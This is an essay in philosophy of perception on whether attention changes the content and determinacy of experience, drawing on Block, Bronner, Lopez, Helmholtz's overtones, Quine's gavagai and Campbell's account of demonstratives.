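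In an experiment published in 1960, George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They often said they could still see all or nearly all of the letters after the display vanished, but they could name only three or four. If a tone indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block takes such results to show that people consciously saw all the letters in some detail. Stazicker thinks Block underestimates how indeterminate the experience may have been. On this view, people might have seen twelve letters without seeing which letters they were, until the tone drew their attention to one row and made their experience of it more specific. The brain must have held information about the particular letters in every row, since people could be asked to report any row. If Stazicker is right, much of this information was unconscious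 until people attended to it, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was.

### Two patches and their ranges

We can test the proposal on the contrast ranges in Block's argument for mental paint, in which an attended patch of 22 per cent contrast looks like an unattended patch of 28 per cent. His ranges are all 12 percentage points wide, so attention moves the range upwards without narrowing it.

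If attention also makes content more determinate, the attended range should be narrower, as in the invented figures in the right-hand column of the table.

| Patch | Block's ranges | Ranges that attention narrows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 per cent, unattended | 16–28 | 10–34 |
| 22 per cent, attended | 22–34 | 22–34 |
| 28 per cent, unattended | 22–34 | 16–40 |

Every range contains the real contrast of its patch. In the right-hand column, the ranges for the attended patch of 22 per cent and the unattended patch of 28 per cent have the same midpoint, 28, so an observer could well judge the patches equal in contrast. But the attended patch's range is half as wide, which might make that patch look crisper to her.

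The match depends on the shift in the midpoint. If attention only shrank the range from 10–34 to 16–28, the midpoint would stay at 22, and it would be hard to see why the patch should look higher in contrast. Block makes a similar point about the idea that an observer goes from seeing "medium-low" contrast to seeing 22 per cent. The observer notices a higher contrast, and a more specific contrast needn't be higher.

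Block accepts that an experience can have a range as its content, but denies that its phenomenal character is correspondingly imprecise. He thinks the experience of the attended patch has a content that attributes a contrast between 22 and 34 per cent, and a phenomenal character through which it presents that content. The word "tall" has an imprecise meaning even when its printed letters are sharp, and Block thinks an experience with an imprecise content can likewise look sharp to the person who has it. He also supposes that the visual system keeps track of where attention is, and imagines a little voice adding that the attended patch's contrast should be adjusted downwards.

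Part of Block's evidence that phenomenal character is sharp was that people can detect a contrast difference of about two points, much smaller than the effect of attention. Jeremy Goodman objected in 2013 that fine discrimination doesn't show that each experience is precise. If one patch looked to be between 4 and 98 per cent contrast and another between 4.1 and 98.1, the two experiences would differ, although each covers almost every possible contrast. Block now accepts that discrimination sets no upper limit on imprecision, and says he never meant to claim that it did.

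### Larger or more exact?

Nanay and Stazicker both cite experiments in which attention improves spatial resolution. Bronner relied on the same experiments in his earlier paper with Ganson, but in *Representationalism and the Determinacy of Visual Content* he thinks they don't support the proposal. He claims only that the arguments for the proposal are inconclusive, not that it is false.

One argument that attention makes experience more definite is that you can say whether a tie is scarlet or crimson if you attend to it, and perhaps only that it is red if you don't. Bronner points out that attention might help in other ways. Your experience may already have presented the exact shade, and attention may have made that information available for you to report. Or attention may have reduced the effect of irrelevant signals, or improved your decision about the colour.

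The experiments on resolution used squares with a small gap in one side. To locate the gap 75 per cent of the time, people needed it to be about 0.15 degrees of visual angle wide when they weren't attending to the square, but only about 0.13 degrees when they were. Bronner suggests that attention made the gap look larger, which could explain the result without people having seen the gap more exactly. Suppose that, without attention, a gap of 0.13 degrees looks between 0.08 and 0.18 degrees wide, and a gap of 0.15 degrees looks between 0.10 and 0.20. If attention makes the smaller gap look the way the larger one does without attention, people will locate the two gaps equally well. Both ranges are 0.10 degrees wide, so attention wouldn't have made experience any more determinate.

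Independent evidence supports this explanation. Gobell and Carrasco found that an attended gap of 0.18 degrees looks as wide as an unattended one of 0.20, and an attended gap of 0.20 as wide as an unattended one of 0.23. The explanation also fits the fact that attention shrinks neurons' receptive fields, which should make attended things look larger if the visual system doesn't allow for the shrinkage. Bronner compares a receptive field to a bowl that you use to measure things by how nearly they fill it. If the bowl shrank and you didn't notice, everything you put in it would seem larger.

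Bronner argues that his explanation is also simpler, because we already know that attention affects apparent size. This is a good reason to prefer his explanation for the gaps, but a weaker one for voluntary attention, because Gobell and Carrasco drew attention with a flash, and involuntary attention often has different effects. Bronner allows that attention clearly could affect determinacy in one case. If you keep your eyes pointing the same way but attend to something nearer, the lenses of your eyes may refocus, and other things become blurred. But nothing in the examples of the lights, the crossing lines or the grid of squares seems to become blurred or sharp.

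His explanation also gives representationalists a different reply to those examples, since the attended light might look slightly larger. Bronner leaves open whether it does.

Lopez, in *Attention and Representational Precision*, gives a reason to think that better resolution can make at least some contents more exact. If you see a dotted line too poorly to tell it from a solid one, your experience presents something dark between one end and the other, and it would be just as accurate if a dot were missing or slightly out of place. If you then see the separate dots, your experience is accurate only if there is a dot in each of those places, so it is more exact about where things are. It would still rule out arrangements that the earlier experience allowed even if, as Bronner could reply, you can now see the spaces between the dots because attention makes them look larger.

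### Block's argument from precision

In 2015 Block gave a new argument, which depends on a comparison between direct and peripheral vision. If you look at a cross, a patch of 30 per cent contrast above it looks about the same as a patch of 10 per cent at the same distance to the right, because people are less sensitive to contrast above the point they are looking at. The argument in Block, *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* (2015), goes roughly as follows:

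1. You see both patches accurately, and they look the same, so your experience must attribute to each of them a range that includes both 10 and 30 per cent.
2. When you look straight at each patch in turn, they look plainly different.
3. If two things look the same in peripheral vision and plainly different when you look straight at them, then direct vision has a more precise phenomenal character.
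4. If experiences have their phenomenal character because of their content, then the content of direct vision must also be more precise.
5. Experiments suggest that it isn't.

Block makes the same kind of argument about attention, using the 22 and 28 per cent patches. He argues against the claim that content *explains* phenomenal character, which is stronger than the claim that phenomenal character supervenes on content. Supervenience would allow phenomenal character to become more precise without content becoming correspondingly more precise, as long as content changed in some way.

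Block calls the third step the phenomenal precision principle. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* defends representationalists by arguing that he doesn't adequately motivate the principle. His own figures suggest a more specific objection. He says that if direct vision were no more precise than peripheral vision, it might present the 10 per cent patch as between 0 and 20 and the 30 per cent patch as between 20 and 40. These ranges are as wide as the range of 10 to 30 he assigns to both patches in peripheral vision, but they meet only at 20. That is enough for the patches to look plainly different without either range becoming narrower.

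Block could answer that the ranges may be much wider, so that they overlap almost completely even in direct vision. Mazviita Chirimuuta and David Tolhurst found that people who had learned numbered labels for different contrasts could reliably identify only about four. This might suggest wide ranges, but Block himself attributes it to limits on working memory. One observer identified four contrasts almost perfectly, but made more mistakes with the same four after the experimenters added two others that should have been easy to tell apart from them. Without evidence that the ranges are very wide, the principle is doubtful.

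It is also hard to say what it means for a phenomenal character to be precise. Block explains the idea with examples, such as something that looks crimson up close but only red from a distance. In a commentary, Sascha Fink welcomes arguments against representationalism but thinks the notion of "phenomenal precision" needs clarifying.

### Measuring precision

Even if Block's argument fails, the experiments he cites in its last step bear directly on the proposal that attention narrows the ranges. Robert Hess and David Field showed people three patches in a row and asked whether the middle one differed from the others in position or in contrast. Errors about position were 14 times larger at the edge of vision than at the centre, but errors about contrast stayed about the same. So peripheral vision isn't less precise about everything. However, this experiment compared parts of the visual field,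 not degrees of attention.

Asplund and colleagues tested attention with the attentional blink, in which spotting one target makes people likely to miss another soon after it. People watched a rapid series of coloured discs that included two squares, then picked the colour of the second square from a wheel of 180 colours. They picked a random colour more often when the second square came shortly after the first than when it came much later. But their non-random answers clustered just as closely around the correct colour in both cases, with standard deviations of 20.4 and 20.6. Asplund and colleagues concluded that people either missed the colour or saw it as precisely as usual.

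Lopez thinks that this doesn't show that experience is equally precise without attention. People who saw the second square despite the blink may have had some attention left for it. Lopez also points out that Asplund and colleagues measured the precision of a *set* of answers, whereas the proposal concerns the range that a single experience attributes. If a square looked to be somewhere between vermilion and orange, a person might choose any colour in between, and wider ranges would then give more scattered answers. But if she always chose the middle of the range, her answers could cluster closely however wide it was. Since the experiment doesn't establish how people choose, it is weak evidence against the proposal. It isn't evidence for the proposal either, and Lopez claims only that the results are compatible with narrower ranges under attention.

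### Attending to a place or to a feature

Block has another reason to doubt that attention to a place makes contrast or colour more exact. To narrow a range, the visual system would have to suppress some of the values in it, which makes sense only if there is some sign that they are irrelevant. If you are looking for something red, it makes sense to suppress green, but if you are attending to the left side of a screen, it makes sense to suppress the right side, not any particular colour on the left. He therefore expects attention to a place to make experience more exact about location, and attention to a feature to make it more exact about that feature.

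In 2009, Ling and colleagues tested both kinds of attention by asking people which way most of the dots in a moving cloud were going. When many dots moved at random, attending to the right direction helped, but attending to the dots' location did not. When few dots moved at random, attending to their location did help. Lopez reports that Trey Boone takes this as evidence that attention to a place can also make our experience of features more precise, because strengthening a signal can work as well as reducing interference. For example, turning up a quiet radio lets you make out more of the words.

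Block would reply that this kind of attention strengthens a neuron's responses to every direction of motion without narrowing the range of directions it responds to. Lopez questions whether we can infer the range of values an experience presents from a neuron's responses. A neuron responds more strongly to some values than to others, so a graph of its responses has a peak. An experience that presents a man as between 175 and 180 centimetres tall has no such peak, unless it also presents some heights as more probable than others, and Block is reluctant to say that it does. Until someone explains how neurons' responses determine the range in an experience, we can't use measurements of those responses to establish whether attention to a place narrows the range of contrasts or colours.

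Location is different, because Block and Lopez both expect attention to a place to make experience more exact there. That may be enough for a representationalist to explain the case of the two lights. Chalmers suggested that the attended light might seem to be in a more exact position, so the content of experience could change when attention shifts, even if the light's colour and brightness looked the same.

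## What exactly is attended to

If attending to the left light makes its position seem more exact, the observer may have been attending to the place rather than the light. She could also have been attending to the light's colour, and her gaze would be the same in every case. Watzl's examples of things people can attend to include glasses, places, flashes, the rustling of leaves, shapes, and facts, such as the fact that something is absent.

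What a person attends to can make a practical difference. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children who attended to a marshmallow as a white, cloud-shaped thing could wait much longer to eat it than children who attended to it as a treat. Watzl's explanation is that the two groups attended to different features of the marshmallow.

A person's beliefs don't always determine what she is attending to. Watzl imagines a detective who attends to a red spot on a wall because she believes it is the victim's blood. If the spot is actually jam, she is attending to jam.

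### One note on a piano

The overtone that James borrowed from Helmholtz is a hard case, because everything the listener might attend to comes from the same source. A piano string vibrates as a whole and also in halves, thirds and so on. Each kind of vibration adds a simple tone, which Helmholtz called a partial. The lowest partial usually determines the note's pitch, and the mixture of higher partials gives the note its timbre, or tone quality. The G that James mentions is the partial from vibration in thirds. When the low C sounds, a listener could attend to its pitch, its timbre, the G, or the note as a whole.

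Helmholtz, in *On the Analysis of Musical Tones by the Ear*, distinguishes two ways of perceiving a partial. We perceive it *synthetically* when it affects how the note sounds but we can't pick it out, and *analytically* when we hear it as a distinct part. Someone who attends to the C's timbre therefore hears the G synthetically, without attending to it. Playing the G first, as in James's example, helps her hear it analytically.

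Some people objected that the listener only imagines the G because she has just heard it. Helmholtz answered with another partial of the C, a high E. On a piano with standard tuning, the E string is slightly sharper than the E within the C, and a listener can hear the difference. He also found that plucking the C string a third of the way along removes the G partial, and listeners then don't hear it. So even if James is right about the role of imagination, the listener attends to the tone in the note, not the one she imagines, since the two can differ in pitch.

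Helmholtz also blew air across two bottles tuned an octave apart. After sounding them in turn, he could hear both tones when they sounded together, but only for a while. The higher tone gradually merged into the lower one, whose quality changed from the "oo" in "too" to the "oa" in "toad". The bottles made the same sound throughout, so, as Helmholtz concluded, the number of tones a listener can pick out depends partly on her memory and attention.

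Facts about the listener's brain could presumably show whether she was hearing one tone or two, but they might not settle exactly what she was attending to. When she hears the G distinctly, she could be attending to the tone or only to its pitch. A simple tone has few other features, so it is hard to say what the difference would be.

### A place for an object

If attention is an attitude, attending to a timbre has an object, just as fearing a spider does. A process of selection must also select something. But this doesn't settle what is attended to, because selecting the left light may also improve the perception of its colour and position. On Watzl's theory, a person attends to whatever the prioritized part of her experience is about. But he identifies the parts of experience by the difference they can make to attention, so we can't first find the prioritized part and then use it to work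 out what she is attending to.

Watzl accepts that perception can have an indeterminate object. He imagines prisms that combine light from a hundred sources so that an observer seems to see a dagger. She sees something, but he thinks it is highly indeterminate which thing she sees. If she attends to the apparent dagger, what she attends to is presumably just as indeterminate. This need not be a problem for the view that attention is an item, since a person can point at a mountain range without pointing at any particular peak.

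For adverbialists who tie attention to tasks, a driver strictly speaking attends to driving, so they must first explain what it is for her to attend to the road. They could say that she attends to whatever she deals with in driving attentively. But then she would also be attending to the steering wheel, which experienced drivers seldom do. The proposal also doesn't account for Levy's learner, who watches without driving.

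Koralus offers a better reconstruction. A task determines a question, and focus picks out something from the question's domain. Suppose two listeners hear the C played on a piano. One wants to know which pitches it contains, and the other wants to know whether the piano sounds bright or dull. The first question has pitches in its domain, and the second has tone qualities. The listeners therefore attend to different things because their tasks differ, although the same sound reaches their ears.

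The task doesn't always determine the object of attention, however, because focus can move while the task stays the same. Someone listening for an incompetently played instrument in an orchestra may focus on one instrument and then another. The task limits the candidates, but other influences, such as how much an instrument stands out, help determine which one she focuses on. Koralus also considers paying attention to a child, which he takes to mean being ready to deal with whatever issues arise from the child, such as a question or a request. This account fits a parent at the dinner table better than one gazing at a sleeping baby.

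Adverbialists can avoid these difficulties by leaving out the task and saying that a listener attends to whatever she hears attentively. They would then get the object of attention from perception, much as Watzl does. Any remaining indeterminacy about what she hears attentively would be a problem for both views.

### What the visual system selects

To find out whether people attend to places, features or whole objects, psychologists have tested which judgements people can make together. In *Selective attention and the organization of visual information*, Duncan (1984) reports four experiments in which 108 people briefly saw a tiny box with a line through it and judged one or both. They could make two judgements about the same object, such as how the line tilted and whether it was dotted or dashed, as accurately as one. They did worse when one judgement was about the line and the other about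 the box. The objects overlapped, so differences in location couldn't explain this, and neither could the difficulty or similarity of the judgements.

*Objects and attributes in divided attention* (Duncan and Nimmo-Smith, 1996) extended the result to brightness, texture, length, location and motion. Colour was a partial exception, because judging the colour of one object interfered only with judging surface features of the other.

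In 1999 O'Craven and colleagues showed people a face and a house in the same place, with one of them moving. When people attended to the motion, the brain's response to whichever picture was moving also increased. This might be because people who try to attend to a property end up attending to the whole object, but attending to a face's motion could also improve processing of the face without people attending to the face itself.

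The benefits of attention can also extend beyond the selected object. In *Space-, object-, and feature-based attention interact to organize visual scenes*, Kravitz and Behrmann (2011) tested biased competition's prediction that attending to a thing should affect several kinds of representation at once. They found that drawing attention to one object also helped people respond to others that shared its colour, shape or learned meaning. It would be odd to conclude that people were attending to all of those objects.

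These experiments measure which information people process better, and adverbialists and process theorists can both accept the results. But adverbialists who tie attention to tasks still have to explain Duncan's result. Judging two features of the line involves two tasks, and so does judging one feature of the line and one of the box, yet the tasks interfere with each other only in the second case. Mole would need separate evidence that only the second pair of tasks competes for resources.

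### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine raised a more radical problem in 1960. He imagined a word, "gavagai", that people utter when and only when a rabbit is present. It could mean *rabbit*. It could also mean *undetached rabbit part*, such as an ear still on the rabbit, or *rabbit stage*, a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. We can raise the same problem about what a person sees, or attends to, when she looks at a rabbit.

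In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* (2020), Ben White argues that attention helps determine what perception represents. White first argues that causes can't determine this, because rabbits and rabbit stages have the same effects on our eyes, so a mental state that represents whatever causes it would represent both equally. Evolution can't determine it either, because a creature that evolved to detect rabbits also evolved to detect undetached rabbit parts. White thinks that what an experience is like can better determine what it represents.

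According to White, different ways of attending to a rabbit make different candidates for the object of the experience stand out, much as attention can affect what we see in an ambiguous figure. Attention also influences which features the visual system binds together as belonging to one thing. White's argument doesn't depend on whether attention changes apparent contrast. Even if Beck and Schneider are right that attention only makes things more salient, salience could determine which thing an experience is about.

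We can attend to something only if there are candidates to select from, however. John Campbell gives the example of a glass in someone's hand, where the parts of the glass are no closer to one another than they are to the fingers. Attending to that region wouldn't separate the glass from the hand. White therefore appeals to the grouping principles that Max Wertheimer and other Gestalt psychologists described. We tend to group things that are close together, look similar, move together, or form a smooth or closed outline. A rabbit has a continuous outline, and its front and back hop away together, so we see one lasting animal. William Prinzmetal's review supports the idea that grouping comes before selection, because when people wrongly combine the features of different items, they do so more often within a group than across groups.

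Grouping explains why someone looking at a rabbit would say she sees one thing, and not two ears, four legs and a tail. But it may not rule out every other candidate for what she sees, because a single whole made of undetached parts has the same outline as the rabbit, and a series of rabbit stages follows the same path. White can say that the rabbit looks like one enduring animal, but Quine's problem is to explain why the experience presents an enduring animal and not a series of stages.

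White also considers the objection that experience plays no role here, because unconscious processing could group the features and determine the content by itself. White replies in part that we would have little reason to think grouping affects perceptual content if it didn't affect experience. In the Kanizsa figure, three black discs with wedges missing look like three whole discs partly covered by a white triangle, and our main reason for saying that we represent a triangle is that we seem to see one. But this shows only how we find out about the content, not what determines it, just as we can find out about a fire from smoke that didn't cause it.

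White's stronger reply is that unconscious states have determinate contents only because of the conscious experiences they normally help to produce. Otherwise their contents would have to come from causes or biological functions, which White has argued can't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages. The reply is reasonable if one accepts that earlier argument, but a defender of causal theories would dispute both the argument and the reply.

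White's proposal also assumes that a person can attend to the rabbit in different ways. If these ways differ only in whether she attends to the rabbit or to its parts, the proposal already assumes an answer to the question of what she is attending to.

### What "that" refers to

A similar worry applies to using attention to explain thought and language. Campbell argued in 2002 that attention explains how we know what words like "that" refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his arguments. In the first, someone in a room with several women says something about "that woman". According to Campbell, you know which woman the speaker means only if you attend to the right one and know that the speaker was attending to her. The second concerns inferences such as "That is round; that is red; so that is round and red", which are good only if "that" refers to the same thing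 throughout. Campbell thinks this requires attention to stay on that thing.

The example of the women shows that attention helps people find out what a speaker means, but it is weaker evidence that attention fixes what the speaker means. The argument about inference is better, though it seems too strict. Someone who glances away from a tomato and back can still reason about the same tomato if she has kept track of it.

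Peter Geach objected in 1956 to using attention to explain what a judgement is about. He thought that attending to something we perceive either isn't enough to make a judgement be about it, or is enough only because "attended to" is "a mere word for the very relation" we wanted to explain.

Imogen Dickie answered the charge of circularity in 2011 by starting from psychologists' theories of how attention tracks objects over time. Suppose a woman follows a rabbit through long grass, notices that it is brown, later notices that it is limping, and concludes that one animal is both brown and limping. Because she has tracked the rabbit, it isn't just luck that both observations are of the same animal. Dickie argues that the woman can think of the rabbit as "that" because tracking rules out this kind of luck. The explanation isn't circular, because we can describe tracking without mentioning thoughts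 about the rabbit.

Tracking explains well why the woman is thinking about this rabbit and not another one nearby. It helps less with Quine's alternatives, since anyone who tracks a rabbit also follows the path of its undetached front half. Dickie could appeal to how people justify their beliefs, which is central to her later theory of reference. If the woman learns that the ears are white, she doesn't conclude that "that" is white, so her thought is probably not about the ears.

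Campbell's view conflicts with Locke's version of adverbialism, on which attention can't help explain how thinking is possible. But an adverbialist who takes attention to be a way of perceiving could accept Campbell's view, because the way someone does one thing can explain how she is able to do another. For instance, a walker may be able to find her way because she read a map carefully.

Neither tracking nor grouping easily explains how a listener can think "That is a G" about the overtone. Helmholtz pointed out that the partials of a note usually begin, swell and stop together, which is partly why they are hard to separate. By the Gestalt principles, they should form a single sound. Yet the listener can pick out the G if she knows what to listen for, and at first it helps her most to remember a note she has just played.
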